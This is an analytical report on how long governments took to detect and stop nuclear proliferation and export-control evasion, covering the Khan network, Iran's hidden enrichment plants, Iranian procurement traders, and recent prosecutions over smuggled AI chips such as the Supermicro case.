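The whole export business lasted about 17 years on either account, but the accounts differ on how much of that time passed before it was detected and how much passed between detection and shutdown. The Libyan row starts with the first centrifuges. Counting from the deal for P-1 information would lengthen that detection lag to between nine and eleven years. The end date for Iran, 1996, marks a time when Iranian orders had slowed and Khan was looking for other buyers, and no authority had cut off the supply.

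### Did the agencies miss the exports, or watch them?

Laufer argues that Western intelligence completely missed Khan's change from importer to exporter. Einhorn likewise recalls that officials knew Khan travelled a lot but assumed he was shopping for Pakistan, and that they thought Iran had turned to Russia for its nuclear supplies. Analysts also underrated Khan's customers. According to *Case Study*, they generally regarded Libya before 1999 as too inept to have run a working weapons programme.

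The 1989 reports are the main difficulty for this account because they gave the CIA a first warning within about two years, even if analysts made little of them. These few reports about Iran did not reveal a network with several customers, and thirteen years is a reasonable estimate of how long it took to understand the whole business. But the agencies did not need to understand all of it to act against the sales to Iran.

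The opposite account, that Washington knew and chose to wait, relies on two motives. One is the relationship with Pakistan. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski wrote to Carter that non-proliferation could no longer dictate policy towards Pakistan. The Reagan administration then waived nuclear sanctions to send Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid. The Arms Control Association argues that this "blind eye" let Khan build his supply network. A 1985 law barred aid to a nuclear-armed Pakistan. A former deputy director of the CIA has stated that Pakistan had the bomb by 1987, but Washington did not apply the law until 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan. The attacks of September 2001 made Pakistan a vital ally again.

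Most of this evidence, however, concerns Pakistan's own bomb, and there were no exports yet in 1979. The policy helped make the later exports possible by leaving Khan's suppliers in business, but it is not evidence that officials knew of the sales to Iran and ignored them. From 1989 to 1998, the record fits neglect better than a decision to wait.

The evidence for the other motive, gathering intelligence, is much stronger, at least from 2000 onwards. Einhorn told the Los Angeles Times that the United States could have stopped the network as it knew it "at any time", but "the case for waiting prevailed". A former intelligence officer said the CIA and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, feared exposing their sources. In an interview for WHYY's *Peddling armageddon*, Douglas Frantz, co-author of a book on the case, alleged that the CIA watched for four years because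 it was addicted to information.

People who defended the wait argued that an early move would have removed a few middlemen and left the rest to regroup, and that Pakistan would not have allowed much more. Richard Falkenrath, who worked on the National Security Council staff in 2001, remembered colleagues asking what could be done about Khan and what Pakistan would tolerate. On this view, waiting worked because by late 2003 the agencies knew enough to persuade Libya to disarm and hand over the evidence against Khan.

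How dangerous it is to wait depends on the customer. When the agencies linked Khan to Libya in April 2000, Libya had 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200. Nearly everything else came during the response lag, including two tonnes of uranium gas, a machine workshop, the first large consignments of P-2 parts and the weapon documents. American, British and IAEA teams later dismantled some 500 tons of equipment. But Libya never enriched any uranium, and much of the equipment had barely been unpacked, so waiting turned out to be less dangerous than it looked at the time. CIA analysts had estimated that Libya might have a weapon by 2007, and *Case Study* criticises them for assuming that a country which buys parts can make them work.

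The transfer of the weapon documents is harder to excuse. The network delivered them at least 18 months after the agencies had identified Libya as a likely customer, and it is uncertain whether the Americans or British knew of the transfer before Libya disarmed. Drawings can be copied, so recovering Libya's set did not rule out other copies.

Waiting after 2000 probably made little difference in Iran's case, because the last known deliveries to Iran were in 1996. George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment objected that nothing was gained by waiting while Iran obtained equipment and knowledge. That criticism applies better to the years after the 1989 warning than to the surveillance of 2000 to 2003.

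Only Pakistan's government could arrest Khan, and how long it took to detect his exports is also disputed. *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets* (Yourish and D'Souza) reports that a State Department spokesman said Washington had shared information about proliferation for years. President Pervez Musharraf, who took power in 1999, said he first suspected Khan in February 2000 but received no American evidence until October 2003. If his account is true, Pakistan took about 13 years to suspect the exports and four more to end them. But Khan reportedly told interrogators that a former army chief had approved the help to Iran. If that is true, part of the Pakistani state knew from the beginning and there was no detection lag.

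### What ended the sales

The agencies had at least one source inside the network, but accounts disagree about who it was and when the help began. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had worked with Khan since the 1970s, admitted with his sons Urs and Marco that they had supplied Libya's programme. Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* describes a contract of 18 June 2003 under which a CIA front company paid the family a million dollars. Dawn's *Swiss family used to thwart N supplies, says NYT*, based on a *New York Times* report, dates Urs's recruitment to 2000. A parliamentary report quoted by Swissinfo says CIA agents won over Marco on 21 June 2003, three days after the contract. Urs may have worked with the CIA before his family joined, which would reconcile the dates, but Friedrich testified that he had made the first contact himself, and Urs did not contradict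 him.

A Libyan source gave TIME a still earlier date. He claimed that in late 2003 CIA officers played the Libyans a tape of a 1997 meeting in Casablanca attended by Khan, Tahir and two Libyan officials, and he suspected Tahir of wearing the microphone. If the CIA had the tape in 1997, it knew of the Libyan sale from the start, and its response lag was more than six years. But someone could have recorded the meeting and given the CIA the tape years later.

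The sales continued while intelligence agencies used their inside information only to learn more. In August 2003 British intelligence heard that a shipment would leave the Malaysian factory for Libya. American satellites tracked it through Dubai, and on 4 October the German-owned ship *BBC China*, bound for Tripoli, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in Italy. Authorities there removed five containers holding parts for about 1,000 centrifuges, a tenth of Libya's order. They missed another container, of P-2 parts, which Laufer records reached Libya in March 2004 and was reported by the Libyans themselves.

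The seizure came during negotiations. Muammar Gaddafi's son Seif Islam had approached British intelligence in March 2003, when Libya wanted relief from sanctions, and the talks had dragged on through the summer. The captured parts made it difficult for Libya to deny its weapons work and let American and British officials show what they knew without revealing all their sources. On 19 December Libya publicly renounced its weapons programmes, which gave investigators access to the equipment, weapon documents and payment records.

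James Lawler, the CIA officer who led the operation against the network, recalled in Rediff's *I'm going to kill that son of a* (2025) that the agency's director, George Tenet, personally briefed Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf. In early 2004 Secretary of State Colin Powell warned Musharraf that the United States would soon make the matter public. Khan confessed on television on 4 February, and Musharraf pardoned him soon afterwards.

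Probably none of these steps would have been enough alone. Talbott had tried diplomatic pressure in 1999 without evidence he could show, and Sharif denied the trade. Musharraf forced Khan out of his laboratory in March 2001, partly over suspected proliferation, but the network made its largest deliveries to Libya after that. Without the Libyan defection, Khan could have responded to a seizure by blaming the Malaysian factory, whose managers believed they were making parts for the oil and gas industry.

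### What the records leave out

Members of the network realised in the summer of 2002 that they were under surveillance and began shredding papers and deleting e-mails, investigators told the Los Angeles Times. Under American pressure, the Swiss government later secretly destroyed about 900,000 files from the Tinner case. Copies survived elsewhere, and prosecutors rebuilt enough of the case to obtain guilty pleas in 2012. The Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* reported Khan's claim that the lost files would have helped to clear him. Pakistan never let outsiders question him in person, and he died in 2021.

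Courts convicted only a handful of the roughly 50 key people in the network. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including weapon-design material, was electronic, and nobody knows how many copies remain. According to NBC Bay Area, a CIA team copied bomb designs from Marco Tinner's computers in June 2003 and left the originals in place.

Khan may have had other customers. He visited 18 countries between 1997 and 2003. Egypt is believed to have refused an offer, and Pakistani investigators concluded that Syria received nothing, though Albright and Hinderstein treat that as unsettled. Iraq is the clearest known case of a failed sale. According to an Iraqi memo, Iraq was offered a bomb design and enrichment help in late 1990 but suspected a sting. The memo was found in 1995 by weapons inspectors, who were in Iraq only because it had lost the Gulf War. A similar offer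 to a country that never had to admit inspectors might still be secret.

The people who tell this history also have interests in it. John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, called the operation the closest thing he had seen "to a perfect intelligence operation" in a tribute to Lawler quoted by the University of Texas at Austin. In his memoir, quoted by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2008), Tenet dates the agency's access to the network to the late 1990s. But Tenet also says that when the CIA told the Libyans it believed they had paid $100 million, they answered that they had thought the price was $200 million. The CIA's figure for the network's biggest sale was half the Libyans' figure, so the agency had not penetrated the whole network.

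Officials who claim early access leave themselves open to criticism, because the earlier the CIA got inside the network, the longer it let the sales continue. That makes Tenet's date somewhat more believable than a simple boast. Friedrich Tinner had a motive to give a later date, because he was pleading guilty to crimes committed up to June 2003 and would have found it awkward to explain how he could have worked for the CIA throughout.

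The IAEA's reports are the most useful check, since inspectors compared the customers' statements with equipment, payment records and interviews with suppliers. The agency calls a country's statements "consistent" when they agree with its own findings, and "not inconsistent" when inspectors only found nothing credible against them, often because the events were too old to verify. It judged Libya's account of its P-2 purchases consistent, but its account of its work in the 1980s only not inconsistent. The delivery dates after 1997 are therefore fairly reliable. Inspectors have not been able to check the dates of first warning, which come from officials' memories and the parts of the record that governments chose to release.

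## Inspection records on Iran's hidden plants and purchasing networks

After its first purchases from Khan, Iran evaded nuclear controls by building plants without telling the IAEA and by buying foreign parts through traders who lied about where the goods were going. Accounts of its programme often merge the two. Because a plant cannot move, its secrecy soon ends once a government has found it and told the inspectors, whereas a trader can register another company and carry on selling. Inspectors' reports supply many of the dates for the plants but almost none for the traders.

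### What Iran admitted in 2003

In February 2003 Iranian officials told the IAEA that they had begun designing centrifuges about five years earlier and had never tested one with nuclear material. The IAEA recorded this account in June in *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the first of three reports it issued under that title that year. By the August report, the agency's centrifuge experts had recognised the machines as an early European design. They judged that nobody could have got so far without testing them with uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. Iranian officials then said that the programme had begun in 1985 and that drawings had arrived through a foreign intermediary around 1987. In October, eight months after denying the tests, they admitted to them.

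A missing 1.9 kilograms of gas had helped discredit Iran's earlier account. In 1991 Iran had imported about 1,800 kilograms of uranium compounds without reporting them, and the supplier country confirmed this only after repeated requests from the IAEA. When inspectors examined the gas cylinders in March 2003, one was lighter than Iran had declared. Iran blamed leaking valves, and later the summer heat. According to the IAEA's November report, Iranian technicians had used the gas to test centrifuges at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, in 1999 and 2002.

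The November report also contains the much-quoted figure of 18 years, which runs from the 1985 decision to Iran's admission. That is how long Iran kept the programme undeclared, but it is a poor measure of how long detection took. The CIA had reportedly heard of Khan's sales to Iran by 1989, four years after the decision. Also, Iran's safeguards agreement did not require it to declare a workshop that only made centrifuge parts, though it did have to report its uranium and how it used it. Counting from the 1991 uranium import, the agency took between 11 and 12 years to establish the violation.

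### Natanz

Iran began secretly building a pilot enrichment plant at Natanz in 2001, according to Critical Threats, a research project on Iran and other adversaries of the United States. An exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, is usually credited with discovering it. *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006* (Gerami and Goldschmidt, 2012) describes the press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002 at which the group named Natanz and a second site, Arak.

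But American analysts seem to have known first. Lewis (2007), on the blog Arms Control Wonk, cites reports by the journalist Mark Hibbs that they had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz since about December 2001, based on satellite images and purchasing data. Hibbs also reported that the United States gave the IAEA the site's coordinates in mid-2002, a few weeks before the exiles spoke. The exiles mistakenly described Natanz as a plant for making reactor fuel. Corey Hinderstein, then at the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a Washington research group, publicly identified it as a centrifuge plant in December 2002. The earlier dates depend on Hibbs's reporting, so they are less certain than the date of the press conference.

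The IAEA's director general asked Iran about the site in September 2002 and arranged to visit in October, but Iran did not receive him until 21 February 2003. Corera's *The nuclear shopping-mall* describes the inspectors finding one hall with centrifuges and another with room for 50,000. When one of them asked how Iran had managed it, his escort credited "information off the internet".

Building the Natanz plant in secret may not have been a violation. Until February 2003, Iran's arrangements with the IAEA required it to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material went in. Iran first fed gas into a centrifuge at Natanz on 25 June 2003, so under the old rule the deadline was 27 December 2002. The agency's 2003 lists of Iran's failures include the unreported uranium and the test workshop, but not the construction of Natanz. The evasion therefore began in 2001 if dated from construction,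 but only in late 2002, after the exiles had revealed the plant, if dated from the legal deadline. The construction date is more useful for judging how well governments find hidden plants.

### Fordow

Iran agreed in February 2003 to report any new plant as soon as it decided to build one. In March 2007 it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by this rule, though the IAEA held that a country cannot withdraw from it on its own. Iran therefore has a legal interest in saying that it started its next enrichment plant, in a mountain at Fordow near the city of Qom, after that announcement.

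Iran told the agency that the site was an existing military shelter, and that its atomic energy organisation had received it in the second half of 2007 as a backup in case of an attack on Natanz. That date is convenient for Iran because it falls after March 2007. The IAEA's report of November 2009 counters it with satellite images showing construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Several governments had also told the agency that design work started in 2006. Brannan's *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* puts the start of the enrichment plant between January 2006 and June 2007, and ISIS (2009) saw no renewed building in an image of 10 June 2006. Together with the IAEA's date, these findings point to a start in the second half of 2006.

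Documents that Israel seized from an Iranian archive in 2018 suggest a much earlier start. *Summary of Report* (2019), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, matches an archive photograph and tunnel diagrams to the site. It concludes that construction of a plant for weapons-grade uranium began as early as 2002. The match is good evidence that the tunnels belonged to the military nuclear programme, because others can compare the photograph with commercial images. It is less clear what Iran meant to do there in 2006, because the archive does not cover the site after the programme was reorganised in 2003.

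When inspectors arrived in October 2009, workers were stripping the pipes from one of the two halls. Some inspectors thought the workers were removing equipment for making weapons-grade uranium. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* reports, from a diplomatic source, that Iranian officials said they had changed the number of centrifuges in each group to fit the tunnels, and that this showed the tunnels had not been designed for enrichment. Both readings could be partly right if Iran adapted an old shelter for a secret plant.

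The date of the first warning about Fordow is also uncertain. The Irish Times' *Executed British mole was key to eliminating any doubts that Iran pursued* (2023), a reprinted New York Times report, dates it to April 2008, when Britain received intelligence about the site and shared it with Israel and other allies. The source was Alireza Akbari, a former Iranian deputy defence minister, whom Iran executed in January 2023. His family denies that he spied, and he said in a recording that his confession was coerced, but three Western officials confirmed that the Fordow intelligence came from him. Satellite images had already shown the tunnels, but analysts thought they were for military storage.

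American officials claimed to have known about the plant earlier. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), one said they had known of it "for several years" and had information on its purpose from the beginning. A story from the news agency IPS, carried by Common Dreams (2009), countered that the US intelligence estimate of 2007 contained no evidence of a second plant, and that by the officials' own account they had seen construction consistent with enrichment only in early 2009. The officials had a reason to claim an early date, since Iran had disclosed the site before they did. April 2008 is the best date available, though a warning in 2007 is possible.

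| Site and starting point | Start | First warning | Detection lag | Public exposure | Warning to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, construction | 2001 | about December 2001 | under 1 year | 14 August 2002 | about 8 months |
| Fordow, Iran's account | second half of 2007 | April 2008 | 4 to 9 months | 25 September 2009 | 17 months |
| Fordow, satellite images | second half of 2006 | April 2008 | 16 to 21 months | 25 September 2009 | 17 months |
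| Fordow, Iranian archive | 2002 | April 2008 | 5 to 6 years | 25 September 2009 | 17 months |

The White House explained the 17 months by saying that an unfinished tunnel could have many uses, so the allies waited until its purpose was unmistakable. Then they learned that Iran knew the plant had been discovered. On 21 September 2009 Iran sent the IAEA a short letter about a new "pilot" plant. American, British and French officials briefed the agency three days later, and their leaders announced the discovery the next day. When a reporter asked whether they would have kept quiet otherwise, an official declined to guess.

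Waiting did little harm here, since inspectors found that Fordow, designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, had none installed yet. Exposure ended the secrecy but did not stop Iran from developing its plants. By November 2009, Natanz held almost 8,700 centrifuges under inspection, and Iran went on to complete Fordow as a declared plant. American aircraft bombed both plants in June 2025.

There may also have been other hidden plants. *Figuring Out Fordow*, an analysis from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that Fordow was too small to produce commercial fuel or to be of much use for weapons on its own. One plausible explanation was that Iran intended several such plants and the allies had found one. Iran assured the IAEA in October 2009 that it had no others, and weeks later announced ten more.

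### Iraq, Syria and the record of the inspection system

Iraq hid its work better than Iran did. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began secret enrichment work, some of it in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited. The IAEA found this work only in 1991, nine or ten years after it began, when Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War had given inspectors powers that they never had in ordinary times. Allison and Herzog (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that safeguards largely missed the programme and that detection tends to improve in bursts after such crises.

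Syria's case ended faster. American officials later said that Syria began building a secret reactor in its eastern desert in 2001 and that they received decisive photographs of it in the spring of 2007. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007. The detection lag was about six years and the response lag was a few months. The IAEA learned of the reactor from intelligence agencies only after the bombing, and concluded in 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

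*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares the failures with the successes and distinguishes two levels of IAEA inspection. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the basic level, inspectors check the sites and material a country has declared. They can ask to go elsewhere, but in practice they first need credible evidence of a violation. An Additional Protocol, which the IAEA developed after its failure in Iraq, requires countries to declare much more and lets inspectors take samples almost anywhere.

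Baker went through IAEA documents, reports from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative and a dataset of every country known to have sought nuclear weapons, and checked which kind of safeguards agreement each country had at the time. No country had diverted a bomb's worth of material from a site under safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities under the basic agreement without the inspectors noticing. In North Korea, however, the first inspections under the basic agreement showed that the country had separated more plutonium than it claimed.

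Baker found no major failures under the stronger inspection protocol, and only one country, Iran, that pursued a weapon under it. Around 2020, inspectors took samples at three sites in Iran and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. Baker describes the protocol as "nearly untested" against secret plants. That is a fairer summary than "no major failures", because the countries that accept the protocol mostly have nothing to hide, and his sources would not include a plant that inspectors had missed.

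Fordow makes the record look a little worse. Iran promised in November 2003 to act as if the protocol were in force and did so until early 2006. If the archive's date of 2002 is right, the enrichment site already existed throughout that period, and inspectors did not find it despite their stronger powers. Baker could reasonably exclude the case, since Iran never ratified the protocol and little building seems to have taken place in those years.

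Baker's other main finding is that the IAEA's ordinary procedures did not provide the lead in any of the four countries where, by his count, it investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. In Iran, Syria and North Korea, the leads came mainly or entirely from national intelligence agencies, and in Iraq the inspectors relied on the special powers of 1991. So the date of the first warning is usually in some government's secret files, and the inspectors' reports show only when that government chose to share its information. For Fordow, the two dates are 17 months apart.

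Inspectors are much better at reconstructing the past once they are inside. They can weigh cylinders, compare declarations with suppliers' records and find traces of work that ended years earlier. In July 2003 waste samples contained a uranium compound that Iran had denied producing, and Iran admitted the experiments within weeks. Baker points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive. A chip that someone has used illegally and then moved leaves no comparable trace in the building.

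Even for nuclear material, inspectors cannot certify that nothing is hidden. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 countries with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol.

### The traders

Inspectors have no authority over traders in other countries, so the dates for Iran's purchasing networks come from American sanctions notices and indictments. These show when the government acted but seldom when it first knew. A sanctions notice gives only the latest possible date of the first warning, so detection lags calculated from it are upper limits and response lags are lower limits.

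Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, is the clearest case of a slow response to evasion. From Dalian, in north-eastern China, he sold Iranian military buyers metals and other materials with missile and nuclear uses. The US Treasury sanctioned his company, LIMMT, in June 2006. In April 2009 it sanctioned Li himself, and the Manhattan district attorney indicted him the same day for hiding the company's name from New York banks. In April 2014 federal prosecutors announced another indictment, seized over $6 million from accounts linked to his companies, and alleged that he had made more than 165 dollar transactions through front companies since the 2006 sanctions. The State Department offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest and sanctioned him again in 2019.

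The detection lag had ended by June 2006. The response lag was at least eight years, and no firm date for the end of Li's trading is public. He stayed in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. The American measures could make his business slower and more expensive, but only the Chinese authorities could arrest him there.

Sihai Cheng, a Chinese trader, had been supplying a buyer in Iran since 2005. Starting in 2009, he sent more than a thousand pressure transducers, instruments that measure gas pressure and that Iran needed for its centrifuges. MKS Instruments of Massachusetts made them, and Qiang Hu, an employee of its Shanghai subsidiary, helped get them out of the United States under export licences that named false end users.

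American agents arrested Hu in May 2012, when he visited Massachusetts, and the shipments listed in the charges against Cheng end that year. British police arrested Cheng at Heathrow in February 2014. He pleaded guilty in Boston in December 2015 and was sentenced to nine years in prison a month later. The transducer scheme went undetected for at most about three years, and the supply seems to have stopped within months of the arrest of Hu, who worked inside the supplier.

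The indictment of Baoxia Liu, known as Emily Liu, shows that a trader beyond the reach of arrest can also go undetected for years. Prosecutors allege that from May 2007 until at least July 2020, Liu and three associates used front companies in China and Hong Kong to send American electronics to Iranian military companies. The Treasury sanctioned Liu in July 2017, and the Justice Department announced the charges in January 2024, when all four were still at large.

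On 1 April 2025, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two managers of an Iranian company, Rah Roshd, with buying American parts for military drones. Both were in Iran, so the charges did not stop them. On 10 July, agents at Los Angeles airport arrested Bahram Ostovari, the head of a Tehran engineering company who also had a home in California. Prosecutors allege he had been sending computer processors and railway signalling equipment to Iran through companies in the United Arab Emirates since May 2018.

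| Trader | Earliest dated sales | Known to authorities by | Last dated sales | Detection lag, at most | Response lag, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li Fangwei | 2006 or earlier | June 2006 | about 2014 or later | unknown | about 8 years |
| Sihai Cheng (transducers) | 2009 | May 2012 | 2012 | about 3 years | months |
| Emily Liu (alleged) | May 2007 | July 2017 | July 2020 | about 10 years | 3 years |
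| Bahram Ostovari (alleged) | May 2018 | July 2025 | July 2025 | about 7 years | none shown |

The response lag probably exceeded the detection lag for Li. The published dates suggest the opposite for Liu, though investigators may have known of her trade well before the sanctions. Ostovari's figure has the same weakness, because prosecutors had presumably built most of their case before he landed.

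The traders whom the police caught had all travelled. Hu flew to Massachusetts, Cheng to London and Ostovari to Los Angeles, each apparently unaware that investigators were waiting. Prosecutors therefore have a reason to keep an indictment sealed until the suspect travels, even though the trade may continue in the meantime. Announcing the indictment warns banks and suppliers, but the trader can also learn of the charges and avoid travelling.

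## Criminal cases over smuggled AI chips since 2022

Since early 2025, prosecutors in the United States, Taiwan and Singapore have charged people over smuggled AI chips. As with the traders who supplied Iran, court files show clearly when shipments and payments took place, but are a poor guide to when officials first knew. Most of the claims in these files are still accusations, though the guilty pleas of Alan Hao Hsu in Texas and Ting-Wei Sun in New York are well documented. EconoTimes also mentions judgments in the five American cases it reviewed, without linking them to names. Everything else in the table is best read as an allegation.

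| Case | Alleged conduct | First known government step | Charges public | Alleged value | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 to July 2025 | Office search, July 2025 | August 2025 | millions of dollars | H100 and others |
| Janford Realtor | September 2023 to November 2025 | Agents stopped a shipment, 2025 | November 2025 | $3.89 million in payments | A100, H200 |
| Hao Global | October 2024 to May 2025 | Owner's guilty plea, October 2025, at the latest | December 2025 | $160 million | H100, H200 |
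| Supermicro | about October 2023 to 2025 | Hold on shipments, August 2025 | 19 March 2026 | $2.5 billion | B200, H100, H200 |
| Earthmade Computer | start unclear, into 2025 or later | Arrest, 1 October 2026 | October 2026 | over $300 million | A100, H100, RTX 4090, RTX 5090 |
| Taiwan, nine people | 2025 or later | Detentions, by 30 June 2026 | 24 August 2026 | 74 servers | B300 |
| Megaspeed (press allegation) | unknown | Inquiries, by October 2025 | none | about $2 billion of purchases | Nvidia, various |

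The third column gives the earliest official act with a public date, so the authorities may have had their first warning earlier. Nobody has shown in court that any of Megaspeed's purchases were illegal.

### The Supermicro case

Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, is a California company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded it in 1993, was a director and senior vice president for business development. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office, got a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers in its own name for buyers in China. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1, which had them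 repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped to China. A contractor named Sun, whom prosecutors call a "fixer", worked with the brokers who had the Chinese customers.

Prosecutors say the scheme to divert AI servers began around October 2023 and that Company-1's purchases in 2024 and 2025 totaled about $2.5 billion, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne.

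Supermicro's compliance staff had doubts long before the government is known to have acted. According to the indictment, as described in Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), Company-1 brought Supermicro nearly $100 million of revenue in the quarter ending June 2024. The sudden growth led the compliance team to audit the customer and pause shipments that October. Shipments later resumed, and the team paused them again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that the scheme allegedly survived these checks because Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds removed, Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and false leases made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

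In the biggest known surge, prosecutors allege, the defendants diverted at least $510 million of servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025, about a fifth of the $2.5 billion. At the time, the AI Diffusion Rule was due to require permits for AI chips going to Thailand, and the approaching deadline may have encouraged the smugglers to hurry. The rule never took effect.

In August 2025 the compliance team ordered another review, which recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. The count should have raised questions even if the servers had been real. Dividing $2.5 billion by 2,107 gives almost $1.2 million each, several times the usual price of a server with eight Nvidia chips, so the auditors must have seen only part of what Company-1 had bought.

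Several days after that visit, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1. The request was still in force in March 2026. It is unclear whether the audit prompted the request or officials had already been watching the buyer.

The deception continued after the hold. On 18 December 2025, security cameras recorded Sun and a broker relabelling and repacking replicas of the servers. A Commerce Department officer came to inspect the servers the next day. EconoTimes also reports an allegation that Sun posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm while answering the officer's questions.

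Prosecutors filed a sealed indictment on 17 March 2026 and unsealed it two days later, when agents arrested Liaw and Sun in California. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). He is due back in court in May 2027. Bloomberg's report in May that Chang had also pleaded not guilty appears to be a mistake, because Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reported in October that Chang had never appeared in court, and EconoTimes described Chang as still at large in December.

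Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. (EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, but Reuters reported the plea a month earlier.) One of the four counts, conspiring to obstruct justice, was not among the March charges and presumably concerns the staged inspection. Sun must provide information and testify if prosecutors ask, and will be sentenced in September 2027. The plea is strong evidence that the diversion happened, but it does not establish what Liaw or Chang knew.

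By these dates, detection took at most 22 months, from October 2023 to the hold in August 2025. The public learned of the case seven months later, so counting to the March press release would give 29 months. If Supermicro obeyed the hold, the flow through Company-1 stopped within days, so the seven-month delay let through few or no additional chips and gave investigators time to gather evidence, including the December recordings.

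The ten months between Supermicro's first pause and the government's hold probably mattered much more. If Company-1 spent $100 million in each of the first two quarters of 2024 and $200 million in the third, it would have bought $400 million of servers by the October pause, and more than four-fifths of the $2.5 billion in purchases would have come afterward. Supermicro's doubts count as a first warning only if an authority heard about them. If one did, the detection lag falls to about a year and the response lag rises from days to ten months.

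Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Company-1 is OBON, a Bangkok company, and that Alibaba was one of several final customers. American authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba denied having any business relationship with Supermicro or OBON, or ever using banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Import records partly support the identification of OBON, because its server imports fell steeply around the October 2024 pause and rose in April and May 2025, when the alleged surge took place. The records are not evidence for or against the claim about Alibaba.

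Supermicro is not a defendant. In a letter from its chief executive, Supermicro (2026) described itself as the victim of schemes that deceived both its compliance team and federal authorities. Circuit Magazine reported that a board-led review found no evidence that any current senior manager knew of the scheme. That finding does not cover Liaw, who has left the company. If the charges are true, one of the company's directors was working against compliance staff who were asking the right questions.

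### The smaller American cases

The case with the longest charged period involves ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice alleges that Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang exported chips through it from October 2022, when the controls took effect, until July 2025. BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China* reports that the shipments were worth millions of dollars and included H100s. Agents searched the company's office before arresting Yang on 2 August 2025, and Geng surrendered the same day. Neither entered a plea at the first hearing.

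*Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the people behind Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that never completed a property deal, allegedly received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China and exported 400 A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand. Agents then stopped a shipment of 50 H200s. The charged conspiracy lasted 26 months, from September 2023 to November 2025, but the completed exports took place over about four months, between October 2024 and January 2025.

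Hao Global, a Texas company, bought H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina and exported them under false descriptions. Its owner, Hsu, admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, and prosecutors kept the plea sealed until December, when they announced charges against two other men, Yuan and Gong. In January 2026 the Department of Justice listed Hsu as on bond awaiting sentence and Yuan and Gong as in custody. Investigators must have known about Hao Global well before Hsu's plea, but they have not published when they learned of it.

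American policy then complicated the Houston prosecution, which prosecutors had announced in the same month that President Trump approved H200 sales to China. Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered the government to produce White House communications about chip sales to China, then withdrew the order on 15 June 2026 and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). Liz Cannon, a former Justice Department supervisor, suggested in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* that prosecutors might need a licensing officer to testify that the president's remarks had not changed the rules at the time.

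The new policy does not legally excuse the older exports, because an H200 still needs a licence. But a jury may acquit a defendant because of the new policy, which would take the case off the list of proven evasions even though the chips had left the country.

Agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California, on 1 October 2026. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd et al., 2026), a paper proposing to locate chips by radio, summarises the indictment, which alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore on false end-user paperwork. The servers contained A100s, H100s and two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, which are powerful enough to fall under the controls. Dennis puts the related wire payments at $176 million. The press accounts do not date the conduct, but some of the shipments must have taken place after Nvidia released the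 RTX 5090 in January 2025.

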